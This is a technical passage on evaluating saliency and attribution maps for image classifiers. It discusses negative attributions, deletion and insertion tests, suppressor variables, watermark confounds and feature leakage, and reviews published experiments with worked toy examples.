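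In classifiers simple enough for each pixel's contribution to be computed exactly, negative values correctly predict the effect of removing a pixel. There is much less evidence for pretrained networks, partly because the standard tests barely cover negative pixels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and the insertion test restores them first, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. For a picture x with d pixels, let S_k be the k pixels with the highest attributions. Each test traces a curve of the target's score f as k grows, with a neutral value in place of any missing pixels, and the usual summary is the curve's average height:

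deletion = (1/d) Σ_k f(x without S_k), insertion = (1/d) Σ_k f(x with only S_k).

The toy network from the beginning, with contributions of (6, −3, 2) and a score of 5, shows what these curves miss.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | Score at the start and after each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Signed map, highest first | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 5, −1, −3, 0 |
| Positive-only map, highest first | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 5, −1, −3, 0 |
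| Absolute values, highest first | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5, −1, 2, 0 |
| Signed map, lowest first | x₂, x₃, x₁ | 5, 8, 6, 0 |

Under highest-first deletion, the signed and positive-only maps get the same curve, because changing −3 to zero leaves x₂ in last place. The absolute map scores worse because it removes x₂ too early. But a map that marks x₂ as inhibitory scores no better than one that marks it as irrelevant. Only lowest-first deletion produces the rise from 5 to 8. If the picture also had a pixel that the network ignores, the positive-only map would give it the same score as x₂, and lowest-first deletion could then distinguish the positive-only map from the signed one.

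Deleting a photograph's pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest reaches the negative pixels when little of the picture is left. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore uses highest-first deletion to test the top of the map and lowest-first deletion to test the bottom. It stops after deleting 15 per cent of the pixels because a heavily altered picture no longer resembles the network's training images.

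Some current work does delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, but usually not to test negative values. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes up to 90 per cent of the pixels in this order and scores maps higher when the target's probability stays high. Deleting irrelevant pixels first would also do well on this test. The test also uses only correctly classified pictures, and if the network already gives the target a probability of 0.98, removing counter-evidence can add at most 0.02. Logits have no such ceiling, and *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024), which computes its curves from logits, notes that the score can rise above its starting value during deletion. A test of negative values should look for that rise.

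### How the replacement can flip the result

Every pixel in a fixed-size image must have a value, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that this may introduce error, because classifiers don't learn to interpret missing or replaced pixels. The choice of replacement value can also reverse the sign of the result. The two-pixel contrast network, s = ReLU(b − g) + ReLU(g − b), is again an example, this time with a dark ball of brightness b = 0.2 on a background of g = 0.9.

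| Replacement for the ball | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | |
| Black (0) | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| White (1) | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| The background's colour (0.9) | 0 | −0.7 |

Blackening the ball makes it look like evidence against "ball", while whitening it makes it look like evidence for "ball". Gradient × input gave the ball −0.2, which exactly predicts the effect of blackening it, because the map and the black-deletion test both use black as their reference. The map therefore passes the test even though it gives a negative value to the only thing that makes this a picture of a ball.

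Blurring removes fine detail but barely changes the middle of a large, smooth object, so the object may seem irrelevant. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports deletion with both zero and blurred values, on the grounds that agreement between them is more informative than either result alone. Using at least these two replacements is sensible for negative pixels too, because if the score rises under one replacement and falls under another, we can't conclude that the pixel was inhibitory.

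### Separating positive and negative gradients

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, turn the dependence on the replacement into a test by choosing black or white to suit the sign of the gradient. They split the original saliency map in two before it loses its signs:

positive map = max over colours of ReLU(∂s/∂x),
negative map = max over colours of ReLU(−∂s/∂x).

Two more maps compare the target class's gradient with those of the other classes. The active map keeps only the pixels where the target's gradient is the largest, and the inactive map keeps only those where it is the smallest.

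Llorente and colleagues blackened the highest-ranked pixels in the positive and active maps and whitened those in the negative and inactive maps. Both changes go against the gradient, so they should hurt the prediction. The researchers measured "allegiance", the share of pictures for which the network still gave its original answer, as more pixels were changed. They then calculated the area under this curve, which is smaller when answers change sooner. They tested four new networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes), and two pretrained ones.

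| Network | Black: absolute | Black: positive | Black: active | White: absolute | White: negative | White: inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
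| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Using the sign helped on every network. Under black deletion, the positive map reduced the area by about a quarter on the pretrained networks and by 39 to 52 per cent on the new ones. Accounting for rival classes brought little further benefit, and the active and inactive maps were usually slightly worse. Llorente and colleagues suspect that black and white are too extreme as replacements. These maps also contain many zeros, so nothing was left to delete after about half the pixels.

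The results show that a gradient's sign predicts the effect of a large change in brightness, even though a gradient describes only tiny changes. They don't show that negative pixels are evidence against the class. In the dark-ball example, the ball has a negative gradient, but whitening it removes the evidence for the class and nearly destroys the score. Many of the negative pixels that did damage when whitened may also have been dark parts of the object. Allegiance starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, so it could not have measured any benefit from removing evidence against the class.

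### Checking the sign of the strongest feature

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check signs directly. Their test takes the feature x* with the largest explanation weight w, ignoring the sign, and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer ŷ falls without that feature:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ.

Removing a pixel with a positive weight should lower the classifier's confidence (ΔC > 0), and removing one with a negative weight should raise it (ΔC < 0). Liu and colleagues count a violation when w(x*)·ΔC is below zero, because the explanation then has the wrong sign.

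The test covered eight models that put attention weights on words or image regions. Four were small text networks, built from convolutional or recurrent layers with one of two kinds of attention. The other four (VisualBERT, LXMERT, BUTD and StrongBaseline) answer questions about pictures. The nine datasets span six tasks, including sentiment analysis, topic classification and visual question answering. Each result is an average over three ways of removing a feature: cutting it out of the input, setting its attention to zero, or replacing it with a mask token (for a word) or zeros (for an image region).

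None of the nine explanation methods passed on every model. Integrated Gradients had a violation rate of 4 per cent on BUTD but 23 per cent on one of the convolutional text models. The worst methods were raw attention weights and attention weights multiplied by the size of each feature's internal representation. Both give only positive weights, so they fail whenever the strongest feature lowers the model's confidence, which happened in about 40 per cent of cases on BUTD and LXMERT.

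Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the best general method, attention multiplied by its gradient. The table gives the violation rates in per cent.

| Explanation weight | Yelp (sentiment) | AGNews (topics) | VQA 2.0 (questions about pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
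| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must identify polarity, meaning whether a feature supports or suppresses the answer. The table supports this, but lack of polarity only partly explains why raw attention fails. Multiplying attention by the absolute gradient leaves every weight positive, yet it cuts violations on AGNews from 28 to 7 per cent because it ranks a different feature strongest, one that more often supports the answer.

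When each feature has a single attention weight, the versions in the last two rows differ only in sign, so both choose the same strongest feature. On Yelp, that feature lowered the model's confidence in 15 per cent of cases. The signed version was wrong in only 2 per cent, so it must have given the feature a negative sign in at least 13 of every 15 such cases. This is good evidence that a negative value can correctly identify a feature that lowers the model's confidence.

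The result is less certain to hold for pixels. A word such as "horrible" carries meaning and can easily count against an answer by itself, but a single pixel rarely can. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of layers on both sentiment datasets, and pretrained image classifiers are usually much deeper than these text models. The test also covers only the strongest feature of each input, so it provides little evidence about the many weak negative values in an ordinary map.

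The older measures didn't detect wrong signs. For LXMERT, four common faithfulness measures gave nearly the same scores to inputs with few violations and inputs with many. Liu and colleagues think this is because those measures remove many features at once, and the lower-ranked features, which often have the right sign, hide an error among the top-ranked ones.

### A classifier with exact contributions

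The test can be much stricter when the contributions are known exactly. *Seeing Why*, by Tongloy and Jomtarak, describes optical and quantum classifiers that process the encoded picture linearly until the final measurement, which squares the result. If the amount of transmitted light is held fixed, each class's measured probability minus the share it would get from an uninformative input is therefore a quadratic function of the encoded pixel values.

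The value of a quadratic function can be divided naturally among its inputs. For example, f = a₁² − a₁a₂ equals 4 − 2 = 2 at (2, 1). Crediting the square to a₁ and splitting the product term equally between the two inputs gives contributions of 3 and −1. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline and Shapley values both give this answer, while gradient × input gives twice as much, (6, −2). Removing a₂ raises f from 2 to 4, as its negative contribution predicts.

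Tongloy and Jomtarak trained their classifiers on the ten largest classes of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels. They deleted pixels from 300 test pictures by replacing them with each picture's mean colour. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in per cent for one training run.

| Deleted first | Optical, 2% deleted | Optical, 5% deleted | Optical, 10% deleted | Quantum, 5% deleted |
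|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |
| Random pixels | 72.2 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 55.6 |
| Highest gradient | 68.7 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| Highest gradient × input | 37.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Highest evidence | 36.3 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Most negative evidence | 89.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 94.0 |

Deleting the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest evidence for the true class, about 51 per picture, reduced the optical classifier's accuracy from 73.0 to 8.7 per cent, and deleting the 51 most negative pixels raised it to 97.3 per cent. The plain gradient did little better than chance because it does not account for the pixel's own value.

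The maps were speckled, with positive and negative pixels side by side. Tongloy and Jomtarak attribute this partly to interference, which can give neighbouring pixels opposite effects. The speckle was part of an exact account of the classifier, although people often take it as a sign that a map is noisy. The signs contained most of what the maps showed about the trained model. When Tongloy and Jomtarak shuffled the trained values throughout the model, the signed maps had no correlation with the originals, while the absolute values still correlated at 0.33 to 0.35.

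The rise to 97.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the ranking uses the true label, so the deletions push the classifier towards an answer that is already known. Deleting the most negative evidence for a wrong class would probably raise that class's score similarly. Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge that the model could not use this to correct its mistakes. When they ranked pixels by the evidence for the model's own answer, which needs no label, deleting the most negative pixels never changed that answer and widened its lead.

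The test is also close to the definition of the map, because it replaces pixels with the same zero baseline the map uses to measure contributions. The correct sign for one pixel follows almost directly from the algebra, but interactions among 51 pixels replaced at once could have cancelled the effect, so the result is still informative. However, these classifiers are small and nearly linear, with no stacked ReLU layers in which inhibition could disappear or gradients become irregular. The optical one has 5,124 trained values, and an ordinary small convolutional network reached 85.4 per cent on the same pictures.

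### Signs on a pretrained ResNet-50

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, provide some of the missing evidence for pretrained networks. Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, ranking pixels once by absolute value and once by positive value only. They also removed random groups of pixels and correlated the groups' signed attributions with the resulting changes in the logit. Higher values are better on all of these measures.

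| Map | Ranked by absolute value | Ranked by positive value | Correlation with the change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.014 |

Of these four methods, SmoothGrad was the best at finding influential pixels, but its signs were nearly useless for identifying which of them support the class. This is consistent with the dark-ball argument, because SmoothGrad's signs are gradient signs. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, performed almost as well when they used only their positive pixels. Their signs therefore seem to contain some information, although the correlations in the last column are tiny.

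Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, replaces the single path of Integrated Gradients with a series of noisy versions of the picture that gradually become clearer. They report that it scores highest on both sign-based measures by a wide margin, so better pixel signs seem possible. But none of these measures involves deleting only the most negative pixels. A random group mixes positive and negative pixels, and a map could do well on the positive ranking even if its negative values were noise.

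The best evidence about negative areas in a pretrained network is still the bird experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, which blurred whole regions of Grad-CAM maps.

### Training a map to get a high score

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, which raises the question of how much to trust those scores. The network ranks a picture's pixels, and training rewards it when the top k pixels, for randomly chosen k, are enough for the classifier to keep a high probability for its original answer. Their method, Ra-NEM, had the highest average score (insertion minus deletion, as before) over four pretrained classifiers, at 0.494. RISE, which measures the effect of masking random parts of a picture, scored 0.422, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.374.

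Ra-NEM does not seem to exploit the score in a trivial way, since its maps changed when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier and varied little when they added noise to the picture. But the maps contain no counter-evidence. Møller and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and explain that only the order of the values has meaning. A map can therefore rank first on this measure without showing which pixels lower the score.

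The choice of replacement also affected which of the older methods scored best. The table shows scores for a pretrained ConvNeXt. The last column follows the common practice of blurring for insertion and zeroing for deletion.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur and zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |

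The ranking that Møller and colleagues describe as stable holds across the first three columns, but Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE in the last. A researcher who compared only those two methods could have reported either as more faithful, depending on the column.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier warning that optimising such a score can produce the most damaging sequence of deletions instead of an explanation of how the model works. They prefer to retrain or fine-tune the classifier on the altered images. This makes the altered images less unfamiliar to the classifier, but the retrained classifier is no longer quite the one the map explains.

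Averages over a dataset can hide further instability in the scores of individual images. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found this when they varied the settings of several attribution methods on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

### What a fair test would need

A test of negative values on a pretrained network should start with a map of signed contributions, because the sign of a raw gradient only indicates whether the output would rise or fall if the pixel's value increased slightly. The test should delete the most negative pixels first, stop after a few per cent, and record the output that the map explains. If that output is a logit, the test should record the logit rather than the probability, which can also rise when another class's logit falls.

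The target should be the class the network scores highest or second highest, fixed before anyone looks at the true label. A good share of the images should be ones the network misclassifies or classifies by a narrow margin.

The controls matter more than the size of the rise in score. Deleting the same number of pixels with attributions near zero would show how much any deletion changes the score. These pixels should match the negative ones in brightness and in how scattered they are. Networks are especially sensitive to scattered changes, so repeating the test with small patches would also help. Each deletion should be tried with several replacements, including the map's own baseline, the picture's mean colour and a blur. A group of pixels should count as inhibitory only if the score rises with every replacement.

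The test should compare sizes as well as signs. If the attributions of a group of pixels add up to −3, replacing those pixels with the map's baseline should raise the logit by about 3. A rise of 0.1 would have the right sign, but it would mean that the map greatly overstated the group's negative evidence.

Finally, the test should also delete some pixels that the map marks as zero, because even Integrated Gradients can give a zero to an input that has silenced a unit. Deleting only blue pixels can reveal false counter-evidence, but it cannot reveal inhibition that is absent from the map.

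## Do strongly marked pixels carry information about the class?

An attribution map estimates influence, which is how much each pixel changes the network's output. Someone who sees a bright patch on a map for "dog" will usually conclude that the patch carries information about the class, meaning that it tends to look different in pictures of dogs and cats. But many common methods mark pixels that have a strong influence and carry no information about the class on their own, so a map can correctly predict what deleting each pixel does and still mislead the person who reads it.

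### Pixels that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording with two channels. One picks up the signal of interest mixed with noise such as a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the noise:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d.

Here z is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and d is noise unrelated to the class. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, because it cancels d and leaves z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction even though it can't be used to predict the class on its own.

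Photographs can contain suppressors too. The brightness of an animal's coat (x₁) and the brightness of the wall behind it (x₂) both rise in strong light. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ corrects for the lighting, even if the walls behind cats and dogs look the same.

For z = 1 and d = 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, and gradient × input gives (1.5, −0.5). Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 1 to 1.5, consistent with its negative attribution. If d is −0.5 instead, the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5 and the map is (0.5, 0.5), so x₂ appears to support the class. The attribution of x₂ is always −d, so its sign depends only on the lighting.

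A reader can't recognise suppressors by a minus sign or a small value either. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best model gives the uninformative channel a positive weight twice as large as the informative channel's. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04, but their weighted sum reaches 0.92.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods return for the best classifier when both inputs contain correlated noise. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) all give the suppressor, x₂, a non-zero value. A map that ranks x₂ highly does well on deletion tests, because dropping x₂ from x₁ − x₂ leaves z +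 d, which is a worse prediction.

Methods that use the training data can avoid marking the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern is the covariance of each input with the model's output. The output x₁ − x₂ equals z, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues got the same answer in 2018 by using the noise as the baseline. At z = 1 and d = 0.5, that baseline is (0.5, 0.5), the input differs from it by (1, 0), and multiplying this difference by the weights gives (1, 0). Using such a baseline for a photograph would require estimating how the picture would look with its noise but without its class signal, which is much harder.

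These derivations concern linear problems with two inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition also mark suppressors in simulated data, but warned that it is hard to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

### A watermark with and without a link to the class

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether information drives attribution in networks trained on photographs. They trained small convolutional networks on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced condition, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third condition no picture did.

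The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. AUROC is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The confounded networks' AUROC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermark and class, but fell to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both sets.

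Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test picture and computed

RIW = (mean absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels) / (mean absolute attribution of all pixels),

so a value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels got no more than the average pixel. The table shows the averages for the cat pictures. Gradient SHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients, and the edge filter is a simple formula that looks only at the picture and ignores the network.

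| Map | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training | Confounded training, test picture without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
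| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

All five methods marked the watermark most strongly in networks trained on pictures without it. The watermark's presence in a test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, but whether it had been confounded or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

The second figure understates the difference somewhat, because half of the pictures in that calculation had no watermark, and the training condition hardly matters for those. On watermarked cats, the αβ rule gave 2.11 for the confounded networks and 1.77 for the balanced ones. Judging by the reported standard errors, that gap is about one standard deviation between pictures. But a user normally has only one network, with no balanced version to compare it with, and couldn't tell from a watermark twice as bright as the rest of the map which kind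 of training produced it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, drives the maps much more than what the networks learned. The experiment supports this insofar as strongly marked pixels can lack information about the class, but it is less clear about whether those pixels influenced the output. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the unfamiliar pattern affected their predictions, and some of the attribution it received may have been correct. To settle this, one could measure how much the watermark changed each picture's logit and compare that change with the map.

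A second version of the experiment gives better evidence that the maps follow the picture's encoding. Clark and colleagues inverted the colour scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same. Adding the watermark now lowered the relative attribution of that area, instead of raising it, with Gradient SHAP, the ε rule and, for the confounded and balanced networks, Integrated Gradients. This is the bias against pixels near the baseline that Brocki and Chung found with black squares. Zero means white on the inverted scale, so a pale watermark is close to the baseline. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still marked the watermark more strongly, perhaps because they respond more to its edges.

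The results were similar when the feature was the lightness of the whole picture. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, and in one condition they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer linked to the class. Every attribution method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had been linked to the class.

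All of these maps used absolute values, which discard the signs, and the weight-randomisation tests showed that the signs can hold much of the information about a model. The watermark should raise "dog" relative to "cat" in nearly every picture if the network is confounded, but its effect should have no consistent direction if the network is balanced. Summing the signed attributions inside the watermark, for the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, might therefore separate the two cases much better than RIW did. The networks were also small and trained from scratch, so these effect sizes may not carry over to large pretrained classifiers.

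### Retraining on the marked pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, measured information more directly, by training new networks on the marked pixels alone. Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. It then makes two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k per cent of each picture's pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent, with zeros everywhere else. A new network of the same design learns from each copy, and

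DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels.

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the weakly marked pixels are better for recognising the class.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on four datasets. For simple fully connected networks, the result was positive on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but no better than random for most values of k on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent.

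Networks with adversarial training did much better. This training uses pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, which makes the network robust to such changes. DiffROAR was positive for the robust fully connected networks at every k below 100 per cent, and mostly positive for the robust ResNets. Training against larger changes increased DiffROAR on all four datasets.

The negative results are surprising, but retraining may exaggerate them. Suppose the gradient correctly marks a dog. Keeping only the lowest-ranked pixels then leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a new network could learn to identify the class from the hole's shape. DiffROAR would then be low even though the map was right.

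Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the information about the class was. Each BlockMNIST picture has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every picture. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the block of lines changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of robust networks marked only the digit.

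When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every picture, the gradients of ordinary networks also marked only the digit. They call the original fault feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture also marks places where the class evidence lies in other pictures.

A simplified dataset illustrates why. Each example has ten numbers, nine of them zero. The other number is 1 or −1, which is the class, and its position is chosen at random from the first five. A network can solve the task by adding up the first five numbers. For (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) followed by five zeros, its gradient is 1 at all of the first five positions, although only the third number is nonzero. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network with the largest possible safety margin can behave this way, with equally large gradients at every position where the nonzero number could appear. In their experiment,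 ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units did so too.

Robust training can rule out the simple sum. If an attacker may lower every number by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, and the answer flips. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 would resist this. It could apply

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.35) − ReLU(−x − 0.35)

to each number before adding. After the attack, the third number is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, and the others contribute nothing, so the answer is still correct. The gradient of g is zero at the empty positions, so only the third position lights up. The robust networks in the experiment, trained against changes of exactly this size, also marked only the position with the signal.

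Gradient × input would remove the leakage from the ten-number example even without robust training, because the empty positions contain zeros. It might not do so in BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block contains visible lines. The leakage results are therefore strong evidence against reading the raw gradient as a map of which pixels are informative, but weaker evidence against contribution maps such as gradient × input.

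Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that the gradient amplifies the parts of a network's output that fluctuate rapidly as a pixel's value changes. This may be another reason gradients single out unimportant pixels. For example, the term 0.01·sin(100x) never adds more than 0.01 to an output, but its slope reaches 1. A pixel that affects the score only through this term could outrank one with a steady slope of 0.5, which changes the score more. This amplification helps explain why gradient maps are noisy, but not why they resemble edge filters, because the fluctuation is in the response to one pixel's value, not in the pattern across the picture.

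Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove that the sign of the averaged gradient in Integrated Gradients can change with how much of the path the average covers, and they recommend squared gradients. But averaging over only part of the path is equivalent to choosing a baseline nearer the input, so this looks like the familiar dependence on the baseline and is not a good reason to give up signs altogether.

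### Is it wrong to mark a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that a method should mark a feature only if it is statistically associated with the class. They argue that debugging, scientific discovery and choosing interventions all depend on this property, which most popular methods lack.

One could reply that an attribution map explains the model, not the data. The model x₁ − x₂ does subtract x₂, so a map that gave x₂ a zero would hide part of the calculation. I have no good answer to this as a defence of the map's literal meaning, and methods that track information have the opposite fault.

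 Suppose the picture has a third pixel, x₃ = z, which the network ignores.

| Input | What it contains | Weight | Gradient × input at z = 1, d = 0.5 | Covariance with the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z + d | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | d | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₃ | z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance correctly gives the suppressor a zero, but it marks x₃ as strongly as x₁, although changing x₃ has no effect on the output. For the network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow, a covariance map would mark both the wolf and the snow, because they appear together. The user, who was looking for faults of this kind, could not tell from the map that the network relied on the snow rather than the wolf.

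The proposed property also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. In the deer example from Wang, Powell and colleagues, a method with the property would have to leave both the colour and the shape of a leaf unmarked, although together they determine the answer. Testing for an association once the other feature is known would not separate such features from suppressors, because leaf shape predicts "edible" once the colour is known, just as x₂ predicts z once x₁ is known. Whether x₂ counts as noise correction or as half of a combination depends on how the data were generated, which neither the map nor the network shows.

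The reply doesn't justify every result in this dispute. Blanking the lines in BlockMNIST changed almost no predictions, so a map that marks them as important to the prediction is wrong about the model too. The raw gradient correctly describes only the effect of tiny changes to those pixels.

### Debugging, audit and discovery

The reply weakens debugging least, because debugging starts with a question about the model. If a map marks a watermark, a developer can add the watermark to some pictures, remove it from others and see whether the output changes. To decide whether the network has learned a shortcut, the developer also has to count how often the watermark appears with each class in the training data. In the skin-lesion debiasing experiment, Hesse and colleagues already knew the answer because they had added the patches themselves.

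Skipping the count can do harm. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use a watermark's pixels only to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. Their balanced networks performed equally well with and without watermarks, so a developer who tried to correct them would gain nothing and might lose accuracy. Comparing performance on confounded and balanced test pictures revealed the shortcut without any map.

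A reliable map can help an auditor see whether a network responds to a protected attribute such as sex or race, but not whether its decisions favour one group. Suppose that d in the earlier example is a group difference that distorts the measurement x₁ = z + d. The output x₁ − x₂ is then the same for both groups, although the map marks x₂. If the auditor had x₂ removed, the model would rely on x₁ alone, which would introduce the bias that the audit was meant to prevent. Directly comparing the groups' outputs and errors avoids this mistake.

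This problem matters most in scientific discovery, where researchers want to learn about the world rather than the classifier. A researcher looking for signs of a disease in brain scans wants to know which tissue the disease affects, but even a map that describes the classifier perfectly may mark healthy tissue that only helped to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper gives the extreme example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, and could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Marked regions can still suggest hypotheses, but the evidence for them has to come from new measurements of patients and healthy people.
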